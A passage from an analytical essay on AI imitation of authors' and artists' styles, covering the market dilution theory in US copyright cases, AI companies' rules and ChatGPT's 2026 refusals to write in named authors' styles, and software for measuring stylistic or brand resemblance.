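3. How many sales does the competition take, and will the number grow?
4. How much worse is the threat if developers may copy these authors' books than if they may not?

The thirteen writers who sued Meta lost because they had barely raised the point. Judge Chhabria wrote that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. He also said that with proper evidence he would expect training to be illegal in most cases. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that tracks these lawsuits, points out that this remark wasn't necessary to the decision, so it doesn't bind other judges.

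Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had rejected the same theory. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching "schoolchildren to write well" might produce a great many competing books. He did not think this was the kind of displacement "that concerns the Copyright Act", Mass Law Blog reports. Chhabria thought the comparison ignored the scale, since one model can generate millions of works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity.

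He is right about the scale, but Alsup's objection doesn't depend on it. Copyright has never protected authors from competition by books that take nothing from theirs, however many there are. Chhabria's better answer is that the competition would result from copying the authors' books, and fair use depends partly on the effects of copying. That makes the fourth question the hardest. A model trained on everyone else's romances could still flood the market with romances, so one novelist's books may contribute almost nothing to the harm. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer some evidence for authors whose complete works are used for fine-tuning. For the median author, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of choices by 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality. They conclude that fine-tuning on one author's works to imitate that author should not be fair use, and that general-purpose models have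 a stronger defence.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also disagree with Chhabria about who would suffer. He expected devoted readers to stay with a writer like Agatha Christie, and feared for unknown writers who might have become the next Christie. They reply that readers liked imitations of even the most distinctive voices. But their judges did not compare an imitation with an author's own new work, so the experiment does not refute his expectation.

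Under this theory, an AI romance harms a novelist if it is cheap and good enough to compete with her books, whether or not it reminds anyone of her. Imitating her style might make the harm worse. The U.S. Copyright Office, which endorsed the theory in 2025 while calling it "uncharted territory", counted stylistically similar outputs as a possible source of harm. But a classifier that looked for resemblance to particular authors would still miss most of the competing AI books.

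Appeal courts have so far kept closer to the ordinary question of whether a new use substitutes for the original. In a 2025 case about photographs, the Second Circuit asked whether the new use made "the protected expression of the original" available to the public, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence in the first federal appeal about AI training. ROSS Intelligence had used material derived from Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a rival legal search engine. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", since ROSS wanted to compete directly with the owner of the material it copied. Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance,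 which represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning applies beyond this dispute. But the court stressed that ROSS was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The market dilution theory now faces its main test before Judge Stein, in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI (2026) argues in its motion for judgment without a trial that dilution is "not legally cognizable". Outsiders have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution, according to Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The Association of American Publishers warns of lost revenue and visibility. Kang's own organisation, Authors Alliance, calls the supposed harm "ordinary competition".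 The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep non-infringing AI romances off the market. Matthew Sag takes a middle position in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He thinks individual copyrights are a poor fit for a speculative, collective harm, but accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" might count in some circumstances.

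Stein had not ruled when Kang wrote on 20 November. If he accepts the theory, the authors will still need evidence that AI books are reducing their sales, which the writers in *Kadrey* lacked. Chakrabarty's experiment can't provide it because its participants didn't buy any books.

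## What do AI companies' own rules forbid?

An AI company can refuse to produce cheap imitations without waiting for Judge Stein to decide whether they harm novelists. In July 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT began refusing requests to write like Agatha Christie or Ernest Hemingway, although no court had ordered it to. AI companies publish only some of the rules they apply, so a product may refuse requests that its maker's published rules don't mention.

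### Published rules on text

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition, *Model Spec* (2025), consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. The first edition, from 2024, had a rule called "Respect creators and their rights", listed in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. Under this rule, the model "must respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The rule's two examples were requests for a song's lyrics and for the text of a paywalled article. Both ask for reproduction, so they gave the model no guidance about writing a new story in a living novelist's voice.

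OpenAI kept the rule in its long February 2025 rewrite of the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the platform rules, which users and developers can't override. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said the new edition was meant to cover "all the reasons we intend for our models to refuse" a request. But the December 2025 edition still had no written rule about authors' styles, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026).

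"Respect creators" is vague enough that OpenAI may read it as covering imitation. But then the rule would need to specify how a model should tell Stephen King's style from the horror genre, which anyone may use. If the document is still meant to be complete, the July refusals depend either on a very broad reading of one sentence or on a rule that OpenAI hasn't published.

Anthropic's written position is looser. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, and treats analysis, brief quotation and parody as usually legitimate. Because a parody has to evoke its target, this leaves a good deal of room for evocation.

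### Published rules on pictures, video, voices and music

OpenAI has been more specific about pictures. DALL·E 3, the image model it released in 2023, declines to produce work in a living artist's style. The instructions implementing this rule, which the programmer Simon Willison extracted from ChatGPT in October 2023, were stricter. They covered any artist whose last work was less than a hundred years old, and named Picasso and Frida Kahlo, both long dead, as examples. ChatGPT was to replace the artist's name with three adjectives for the style, then add the artistic movement and the usual medium. It would therefore still aim for something like a Kahlo without using her name.

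OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025 with separate rules for people and fictional characters. Users who wanted to appear in other people's videos recorded a short clip of themselves and chose who could use it. Sora was supposed to block living public figures who hadn't given permission this way, but it allowed historical ones. OpenAI at first expected copyright owners to object if they wanted their characters kept out. Within days, Sam Altman promised owners more control, closer to the permission system for people. That December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora, but not actors' faces or voices. The same exclusion would have avoided the dispute over the *Cheers* robots. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

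OpenAI's rule on voices concerns its own conduct. After Scarlett Johansson complained about ChatGPT's Sky voice, the company wrote that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice". The word "deliberately" matters because OpenAI maintained that Sky was another actress speaking naturally. OpenAI also said in August 2024 that ChatGPT's voice mode may use only a few approved voices, and that a classifier stops the output if the voice drifts away from them. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, instead blocks attempts to clone voices on a "no-go" list, which originally covered election candidates.

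Music services' rules have focused on artists' names. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in June 2024 that "we don't allow user prompts that reference specific artists". Google, by contrast, lets users name an artist in its Gemini chatbot, which added music generation in February 2026. Gemini treats the name as broad inspiration for a track with a similar style or mood, and filters compare the result with existing recordings. Google's rule permits evocation and tries to prevent reproduction, much as copyright does.

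### ChatGPT and the novelists

On 15 July 2026 the research outlet No Latency published an audit of how five chatbots respond when someone asks for writing in a named author's style. ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors, such as Amy Tan and Stephen King, and offered an alternative. It did imitate dead authors, including Charles Dickens, Ernest Hemingway and some who had died recently.

The other four did not follow the same line:

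- Perplexity refused for living and dead authors alike, the strictest response of the five, according to Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*.
- Anthropic's Claude wrote the imitation but added a caveat about originality.
- Microsoft's Copilot did much the same as Claude.
- Google's Gemini wrote it without any caveat.

The Next Web concludes that all the models can do the task and that the companies disagree about whether they should. That is probably right, but the audit contains only 35 responses, an average of seven per chatbot. Chatbots often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so a sample this small can reveal a strong tendency, such as Gemini's, but not how often Claude would omit its caveat.

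The audit was out of date within two weeks. By 27 July, Ars Technica, a technology news site, had found that ChatGPT declined to imitate Dickens and Hemingway as well as living writers such as J.K. Rowling. Asked for an opening scene by Stephen King, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't write in his "exact style" and offered an original piece about small-town dread. Hajdari's *Copyright win* reports that when Fast Company asked for John Steinbeck, ChatGPT declined and then wrote, unasked, a 750-word story set in the Depression. It said it was using "broader qualities" such as stark naturalism and economic hardship. The change reached other languages too. Spider's Web's *Chciałam tekst jak od Sapkowskiego czy Miłosza. ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT would not write like Andrzej Sapkowski, the living author of the *Witcher* novels, or Czesław Miłosz, a poet who died in 2004.

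OpenAI didn't answer Ars Technica's request for comment, so outsiders have had to work out the new rule from ChatGPT's refusals. The best evidence is in Engadget's *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*. Its reporter asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, who died in 1976, and ChatGPT answered that her works "are still under copyright". The Next Web infers that OpenAI's rule, which used to cover living authors, now covers any author whose work is still in copyright.

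That fits Christie, although her novels published before 1931 are already in the public domain in the United States. It doesn't fit Dickens, who died in 1870 and whose books are out of copyright everywhere. Keverenge found that ChatGPT would rewrite the opening of the *Odyssey* as Shakespeare or Christopher Marlowe, which suggests that age matters, though the tests don't show where the cut-off lies. ChatGPT's own explanation isn't strong evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a refusal whether or not that reason caused it, and this one was only partly true.

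The Christie example also shows a problem with using copyright term at all. Copyright expires one book at a time, but Christie's style is as recognisable in the novels that anyone may now copy as in those still under copyright, so a rule based on copyright term has to use one date for a whole career. The author's death is a convenient date in Europe, where most copyrights last for seventy years after it, but a poor guide to American law on older books, where the term depends on the year of publication.

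### What the refusal withholds

The refusal is less complete than it sounds. Engadget thought it might be "just a disclaimer and not a hard no", because ChatGPT went on to offer a story with the qualities Christie is known for. In Keverenge's test, ChatGPT declined to copy King and then described its substitute as a text that "captures the hallmarks of his style", including conversational narration and creeping dread. A reader who knows King might well think of him when reading it, despite the refusal.

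The new substitutes might evoke the author less strongly. Hajdari reports early impressions that they read flatter than the originals, with short paragraphs and little punch. But nobody has yet shown readers the old imitations and the new substitutes and asked which author they think of, so the change in ChatGPT's wording is much better documented than any change in its prose.

A new story in King's voice usually takes no protected expression from him, however exact the voice is. The Next Web therefore overstates the refusal's legal value when it reads the new wording as a precaution by which ChatGPT withholds protected expression and supplies the unprotected mood. The output that Judge Stein thought a jury could find infringing was a plain summary of George R. R. Martin's plot, which a rule against imitating Martin's style wouldn't have stopped.

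The precaution makes more sense as a response to the market dilution argument, which depends on imitations competing with authors' books. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) quotes a researcher from the experiment with MFA writers, who suggests that companies refuse "in the style of" requests and disclose AI authorship. But the most convincing imitations in that experiment came from fine-tuned models, and a chatbot's refusal doesn't stop someone from fine-tuning another model on the same books.

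### Pictures in the manner of Studio Ghibli

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Users could upload a photograph and ask for it in another style, and within hours people were posting family pictures, memes and images of President Kennedy's assassination in the style of Studio Ghibli films. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined in by changing his profile picture. Two days later, *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the company had stopped the trend, citing concerns in the creative community, and *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Studio Ghibli-Style Images After Trend Goes Viral* (Landymore) described ChatGPT blocking such requests.

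OpenAI's stated rule was narrower than these headlines suggest. Best of AI's *OpenAI cracked down on requests for Studio Ghibli's style images* (2025), a summary of a Business Insider report, says the company blocked the styles of individual living artists but allowed broader studio styles. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded the studio and directed its best-known films, is alive. Under the rule, a request that names Miyazaki should fail and one that names Studio Ghibli should succeed, although the two pictures would probably look alike. The rule protects an illustrator who works alone better than one whose style has become identified with a studio.

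Characters seem to fall under a separate restriction. The undated blog post *OpenAI and the Flexible Copyright* describes ChatGPT refusing to make pictures with Pokémon, with any hint of *Star Wars*, or in the style of a 1950s Donald Duck cartoon. The rule about living artists doesn't easily explain these refusals, because the requests named no artist. One user's attempts are weak evidence, but the pattern makes legal sense, because copyright can protect a character in any scene but usually not a style.

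Other companies' image models are often less strict, as Hoag and colleagues' test showed. Midjourney used to advertise a list of artists' names instead of blocking them.

### Gaps in the rules for people and singers

Sora's rules failed in practice too. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, found that people had made videos with his face and voice without his permission. OpenAI expressed regret and tightened its controls in October 2025. That month it also stopped users from depicting Martin Luther King Jr., whose estate had objected to disrespectful videos, and said that representatives of other dead public figures could ask for the same. OpenAI had failed to enforce its rule in Cranston's case, but in King's the rule itself was at fault because it left dead people unprotected.

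A name filter on a music service is easy to get around. In their 2024 complaint against Udio, a rival of Suno, record companies described getting a close imitation of a Mariah Carey hit by typing her name with spaces between the letters. The royalty society GEMA got recognisable songs out of Suno without naming an artist.

The writing assistant Grammarly had an "Expert Review" tool that offered editorial feedback in the voices of various authors, living and dead. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action accusing Grammarly's owners of misappropriating her identity and those of other writers, according to Beers, in *Thousands of AI-written, edited or 'polished' books are being sold*. Filtering users' requests would not prevent a case like this, because the company itself chose the names.

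### Objections from users and writers

Some people who complained about ChatGPT's new refusals had built their work around the old behaviour. One Reddit user wrote that detailed prompts naming specific authors had produced "exactly what I wanted". Keverenge found others complaining of broken workflows and rejected custom prompts. These complaints are reasonable from people who want an exercise or a joke rather than a book to sell, but ChatGPT's refusals don't distinguish between the two groups. The refusals also block some writing that EU law deliberately permits as pastiche.

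Diego Fierro Rodríguez (2026), in *Ya no se puede jugar a imitar a autores con ChatGPT*, argues that ChatGPT's refusals to imitate authors are motivated by legal survival rather than conscience. The timing supports this, since OpenAI is defending itself against many authors. Christie's case does too, because ChatGPT mentioned copyright but not fairness to writers. This remains an inference because OpenAI has not commented.

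Many writers would like companies to go further. Laura Beers, a historian whose work Anthropic used, objects that chatbots can learn both to repeat what an author wrote and to mimic the author's voice. Refusing a request leaves that ability in the model. The Authors Guild asks writers not to have AI imitate another author's style or voice, and warns that they could face claims for infringement or unfair competition, according to The Next Web. The law professor Robert Brauneis, who with Paul Heald found little sign of harm from shared brand names, sees more reason for concern about AI imitating style. He told Bloomberg Law that nobody has been able to imitate individual creators' styles so well and so cheaply before.

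### What sets off each rule

| Rule | Trigger | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT pictures: no living artist's style | The name of a living person | Dead artists, studios, a described style |
| ChatGPT text, mid-July 2026 | The name of a living author | Hemingway, Dickens, a described style |
| ChatGPT text, late July 2026 | An author's name, with copyright term as one stated reason | Shakespeare, a described style |
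| Perplexity text | Any author's name | Probably a described style |
| Suno | An artist's name | Descriptions, lyrics, song titles |
| Sora: people appear only with permission | The identity of a living person | Dead public figures, until someone objects |
| ChatGPT voice mode: approved voices only | The output itself | An approved voice that resembles someone famous |
| Model Spec: respect creators | The output itself, going by its examples | New text in an author's style |

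Most rules against imitating a style depend on a name, because a name is easy to detect and shows what the user wants. As Hajdari notes, this leaves users free to describe the style instead. A name can also cause a refusal when the output would have been harmless, such as when a request for a story in King's style would have produced a generic haunted house story.

A company can look up whether a person is living. The distinction also matters morally, since a living artist can lose commissions to imitations, but King's estate showed that a person's death doesn't settle the matter. Copyright term is harder to look up and, for a style, hard even to define.

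The rules that examine output have so far tested for simpler things than style. ChatGPT's voice classifier only checks whether a sound matches one of a few approved voices. It would have allowed Sky, which was an approved voice, even though the complaint was that Sky sounded like someone whose voice was not approved.

The cola film would pass nearly all of these rules. Nobody typed the illustrator's name, so a rule about living artists would not be triggered, and a music service that blocks names would accept a request for a smoky-voiced jingle. A filter on logos and products might block the bottle if its shape were close enough to Coca-Cola's. To catch the jingle or the street scene, a company would have to compare the finished film with the work of singers and illustrators whom nobody had mentioned.

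## Can software measure this kind of resemblance?

Software can quickly compare the cola film with a large collection of voices and pictures, but it is harder to know whether a high score means that people would think of the singer or the illustrator. To find out, developers need correct answers to check their tool against. Most have used who made each work, or their own annotators' labels. Few have asked an audience, and almost none have used court decisions.

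### Turning resemblance into a number

Most of these tools start with a neural network that turns each picture or text into an embedding, a list of numbers. Things the network treats as alike get similar lists. Suppose, with invented figures, a network gives Coca-Cola's bottle the list (4, 3, 0), the film's bottle (3, 4, 0) and an ordinary wine bottle (0, 3, 4).

The usual way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for all three lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. The two waisted bottles score (4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0) ÷ (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96. Coca-Cola's bottle and the wine bottle score 9/25, or 0.36.

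Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, and none of them stands for anything as simple as ribs or a waist. Which pictures count as alike depends on how developers trained the network. CLIP, for example, learned by matching pictures with captions, so it responds strongly to what a picture shows. Given a generated picture of a dog in a certain painter's manner, it tends to find other pictures of dogs rather than pictures by that painter.

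### Style descriptors

In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to build an embedding that captures a picture's style rather than its subject. They collected 511,921 pictures from the LAION collection whose captions mentioned at least one of 3,840 artists, movements or media. They trained a network to give similar embeddings to pictures that shared one of these tags, and to match each picture with a flipped, rotated or resized copy of itself. They avoided blurring or recolouring the copies, a common practice that would have taught the network to ignore style.

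The researchers tested the software on 80,096 paintings by 1,119 artists. For each painting in a held-out group, it picked the most similar one from the rest, and 64.56% of the time the two were by the same artist. CLIP's rate was 59.4%, and guessing would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Many of the errors confused artists of the same movement, such as Monet with Sisley and Picasso with Braque.

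That weakness matters for evocation, because a picture that scores as close to Monet may only be close to Impressionism. Similarly, any drawing with thick outlines and flat colours will probably have an embedding near those of the illustrator in the cola film, so a high score alone can't separate her style from the genre.

Somepalli and colleagues also asked thirty untrained people to pick, from four pictures, the one by the same artist as a fifth. People did worse than all but one of the programs. This shows that the software is good at attribution, but it also suggests that software may detect a shared style that most viewers would miss, and that therefore wouldn't remind them of the artist.

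To measure imitation, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each artist's paintings and compared generated pictures with that average. After looking at results for 96 artists, they suggested that a score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates it is present. One result supports the measure. Pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low for Grzegorz Rutkowski, one of the painters now suing Midjourney, and the researchers learned only afterwards that the training data for that version had reportedly excluded his work. But the researchers chose the two cut-offs by their own inspection and did not ask viewers which artist the pictures brought to mind.

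The tool did much worse at tracing generated pictures back to an artist. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for "a painting in the style of" a named artist, the closest match in their collection was labeled with that artist's name 24.5% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a dog, the figure fell to 4.9%. These results are hard to interpret because the generator may have imitated the artist badly, in which case the lack of a match was correct.

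### Looking at part of a picture

A score for a whole picture can also miss a small copied element, such as a famous bottle on a table in a crowded restaurant. *AMCR* describes a detector that focuses on parts of the picture. It needs a reference image chosen in advance and access to the generator while it runs. The detector reads the generator's attention maps, which record how strongly each area of the picture is linked to each word of the prompt. It uses these maps to choose which areas to focus on, computes an embedding mostly from those areas, and compares the embedding with every small patch of the reference image. The closest patches count most towards the score.

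The researchers tested the detector on 4,000 pictures that people had graded for similarity to an original, counting any grade above 4 as infringement. The detector was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% for the best of three older measures. Its F1 score was 57.4%.

The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks. The weakest of the older measures had an accuracy of 28.6% and an F1 score of 44.3%, almost exactly what a program would get by flagging every picture if about 29% of them were infringements. If that proportion is correct, a program that flagged nothing would be right about 71% of the time. The AMCR detector would have found roughly 62% of the infringements, and nearly half of its flags would have been wrong. A judge would set aside the ideas and stock elements that copyright leaves free before judging similarity, but the people who graded the pictures did not.

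### Comparing whole bodies of work

A style appears across many works, so it may make more sense to compare groups. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a statistical test for whether two groups of works come from the same creative process, such as one artist or one AI model. It works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding for every work in both groups.
2. Find the average similarity between works within the first group, and do the same for the second.
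3. Add the two averages, then subtract twice the average similarity between works in different groups.
4. Shuffle all the works into two random groups, repeat the calculation, and do this many times.

Suppose the average similarity is 0.8 within one group, 0.7 within the other, and 0.5 across them. The result is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the same process had produced both groups, works would be about as similar across the groups as within them, and the result would be close to zero. If only 9 of 999 random shuffles give 0.5 or more, the p-value is (9 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1), or 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

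Mukherjee and Chang tried the test on handwritten digits, patent abstracts and art. It often needed only five to ten pictures or seven to twenty texts per group. In an earlier study, people correctly told AI-generated art from human art only about 58% of the time. On the same collection, the test found a clear difference between the two.

Such sensitivity helps show whether a generator has a manner of its own, but it is a drawback for measuring evocation. If the test separates Hollie Mengert's illustrations from those of the model that a student trained on them, the cause could be a regularity that no viewer would notice, and people might still take every generated picture for hers. If the test doesn't separate them, that result would also be hard to use, because a test on too few pictures can miss a real difference.

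Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge two other limits. A model that copies a training picture once in a thousand outputs would still count as distinct, so they recommend a separate search for near copies. Someone also has to choose the comparison group, a choice they leave to legal argument. Their broader conclusion, that generators do more than regurgitate training data, goes somewhat beyond the test, because a generator that copied every picture with the same slight distortion could also produce a statistically distinct group.

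They also describe a classifier that Adarsh and colleagues trained in 2024 on about 1.5 million US trademark applications, using examiners' responses to predict whether a mark is inherently distinctive. Those responses are a more relevant standard than the researchers' own labels, but distinctiveness is different from resemblance, since a mark can be highly distinctive whether or not it reminds anyone of another.

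### Asking a model to name the brand

A more direct method is to give a vision-language model a picture and ask it to identify the brand, if any. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) does this for twelve brands, including Coca-Cola, Apple, Nike, BMW and McDonald's. It uses Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. The model was instructed to choose one of the twelve names or "no brand", and to consider shapes, colours and materials as well as logos.

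The researchers wrote 1,759 prompts with the help of a language model. For each brand, about fifty prompts named it and up to a hundred only hinted at it, for instance by asking for a German car. They scored each image generator by the share of its pictures in which the judge named the intended brand.

| Brand | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
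| Coca-Cola | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Apple | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Nike | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Emirates | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Audi | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Two versions of FLUX, another recent generator, averaged 0.74 and 0.73. Newer generators therefore produce recognisable brands more often, though not for every brand. The scores don't show how often an ordinary request would produce a recognisable brand, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already produced a picture containing the intended brand.

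Malarz and colleagues checked the judge using 1,200 pictures with brands, 1,200 made from generic prompts, and labels from human annotators. They report that the judge was right 90.8% of the time and named a brand in 21.3% of the unbranded pictures. These figures can't both describe that set of pictures, because false alarms on 21.3% of 1,200 pictures would be about 256 errors, while 90.8% accuracy on 2,400 pictures allows only about 221. Either the mix of pictures was different or the two figures count errors differently.

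The researchers also compared the judge with object detectors, programs that draw boxes around things they recognise. They trained one for each brand on pictures in which annotators had marked logos, lettering and trade dress. The detectors were right only 54.3% of the time. Malarz and colleagues write that the judge raised fewer false alarms, but their own results show that the detectors did, with a rate of 14.0%. Results also vary widely with the choice of judge. Given the same prompt, the ten vision-language models they tried named a brand in 19% to 56% of the unbranded pictures.

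In their most interesting test, the researchers took 99 generated pictures of BMW cars and digitally painted out every badge. The judge still named BMW every time, so it was evidently relying on the rest of the car, probably including the pair of rounded grilles at the front. This kind of recognition matters in trade dress law, but a trade dress survey would also include a control, such as a similar saloon without the BMW grille. Without one, some of the answers may only show that BMW is a likely guess for an expensive-looking German car.

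The fixed list makes the task easier than real recognition. A shopper who sees the film's bottle has to think of Coca-Cola unprompted, while the judge only had to pick it from a list that included one other drink. Hoag and colleagues' judges, whose task also covered characters and celebrities, were right much less often. The annotators also labeled what was in a picture, rather than reporting what it brought to mind as a sample of shoppers would.

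Malarz and colleagues then used the judge to measure concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it stops producing a brand. Several methods removed the brand by ruining the picture. One method cut the share of recognisable brands in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.1%, but the new pictures scored only 2.6% for similarity to the originals. The least disruptive approach was to tell the generator to leave the brand out. In FLUX this preserved most of the picture, but the brand remained recognisable in 73.2% of cases. The researchers' overall score, the average of brand removal and similarity, can be misleading. One method removed every brand from Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and kept nothing of the originals, yet still scored 50%, while the best method scored 67%.

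### A model judge with legal criteria

Naming a brand requires only recognition, which is one part of a legal test. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, tried to write the other parts into the instructions for a language model used as a judge. Their system, PSALM, compares a source text with a new one using ten evaluators modelled on EU copyright law. Six measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, sequence of scenes and fictional world. The other four check whether the similarity might be lawful because it comes from parody, pastiche, quotation or stock elements that anyone may use.

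The evaluators all work in much the same way. For writing style, the steps are:

1. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compares the two texts on vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical habits, paragraph organisation and tone.
2. On each point it chooses one of five descriptions, from clearly different to nearly identical.
3. A final prompt gives it the six results and a weight for each. Vocabulary and sentence structure get 20 to 25% apiece, and tone gets about 5%.
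4. The model chooses an overall description, which the software converts to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

The weights follow authorship research, which has found that vocabulary and sentence structure identify a writer better than tone does. The character evaluator gives most weight to distinctive traits, development and relationships, and very little to roles such as mentor or villain. This resembles Judge Hand's distinction between Sir Toby Belch and a generic riotous knight. But the weights are instructions in a prompt, so the model may not apply them consistently. Scharrenberg and Sun also chose them without data from decided cases.

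Some of PSALM's legal criteria are also doubtful. Its pastiche evaluator follows the Advocate General's opinion in *Pelham II*, so it gives higher scores for skilful imitation, homage and the absence of criticism. The Court of Justice's judgment also allows humorous or critical engagement. Moses Pelham's song, which the Hamburg court did not regard as a stylistic imitation, would probably score badly. A pastiche must meet every condition in the judgment, but PSALM combines its criteria into one verdict, so a strong result on one can make up for complete failure on another. Scharrenberg and Sun acknowledge this problem and suggest adding fixed rules for necessary conditions.

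The similarity evaluators also treat writing style as a sign of infringement, so a new story in Stephen King's voice could score highly on style and voice without infringing. This is less of a problem for measuring evocation, because two of PSALM's evaluators assess how a text is written separately from its plot and characters. A company would need that separation to enforce a rule against imitating authors.

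Scharrenberg and Sun tested the evaluators on fifty pairs of texts that they had written to represent different degrees of similarity or strength of defence. Each evaluator scored its five pairs five times, and about 95% of the scores fell within 0.1 of the intended value. The character and pastiche evaluators were the weakest and produced all of the worst errors. The pastiche evaluator scored the same homage sometimes as a strong pastiche and sometimes as a weak imitation. The researchers accept that the test shows only that the evaluators apply their criteria consistently. No lawyer, judge or independent reader has checked the scores.

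An earlier tool, AIStorySimilarity, has at least been tested against human ratings. It compares plots and characters without any legal criteria, and according to Scharrenberg and Sun, its correlations with those ratings were 0.72 to 0.85.

They then used PSALM on a small version of Meta's Llama model. They took passages from Dutch books published before 1900, translated them into English and modern Dutch, and wrote about 500 prompts, each asking for a scene that matched one passage. They fine-tuned the model to answer each prompt with its passage, and applied an unlearning method to about 130 of the passages to make the model less likely to produce them. The table shows average scores for those passages, with English in the first two columns and both languages in the last.

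| What PSALM compared | Original model | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Character, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements | 0.21 | 0.25 | Little change |

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model to appropriate style beyond memorising text. Their results don't show this, because the fine-tuned model reproduced the passages almost word for word. A copied passage has the same style as the original, so copying alone could explain the high style scores.

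The unlearned model is a better test, since it no longer repeated the passages. Its style scores were a little above the original model's, which might mean that some of the style remained. But the original model got prompts with only general themes, while the other versions got the training prompts. Those mentioned the books' characters, settings or events and asked for the style of the work or author, which would probably have raised the scores even without training. The researchers also report that unlearning did not return the model to its starting point, but the statistical comparison they print is between the unlearned and fine-tuned versions.

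### Recognising authors and speakers

Forensic linguists use a different kind of tool to test whether a particular person wrote a text. Zeng and Nini (2026) examined whether AI imitations could pass this kind of test in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. They gave GPT-4o samples of a private person's emails, text messages or tweets and told it to rewrite someone else's text in that person's style. They tried four kinds of prompt, ranging from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model made a plan, wrote five drafts and chose the best by voting.

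The researchers ran the results through six verification methods and turned each score into a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score would be if the same person had written both texts with how probable it would be if different people had. The methods mostly rejected the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. One method gave results close to neutral.

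Some methods rejected AI imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. On the emails, one method's rejection rate was 69% higher than its normal rate. This is probably because people repeat favourite words and phrases, while GPT-4o's vocabulary was more varied. Zeng and Nini suggest that some methods may partly be detecting AI writing instead of the absence of the target author.

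These tools can be checked unusually reliably because the researchers know who wrote each text. But correctly ruling out Stephen King as a story's author doesn't show whether the story reminds readers of him. For three of the methods, the researchers replaced most nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical tags to keep the topic from affecting the result. That makes sense in a murder investigation, but it removes the small towns and creeping dread by which many readers would recognise King. The study did not include fine-tuned models, which produced the imitations that trained writers found most convincing in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment.

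Speaker verification works similarly for voices. The software computes an embedding for each recording, and developers use recordings of known speakers to decide how close two embeddings must be for the recordings to count as the same person. The score that David Greene obtained for Google's podcast host would be more informative as a likelihood ratio, which would require knowing how often other men with similar accents, speaking in the same relaxed manner, score as high against Greene's recordings.

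Even a perfect result would show only who is speaking. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay*, good software would presumably have reported that the singer was not Tom Waits. The jury already knew that, and the case depended on whom listeners thought they heard.

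## Which legal tests could become a classifier?

To turn a legal test into a classifier, a developer has to identify what the test depends on, then determine which of those factors a program can examine.

### Why memorisation is a poor guide

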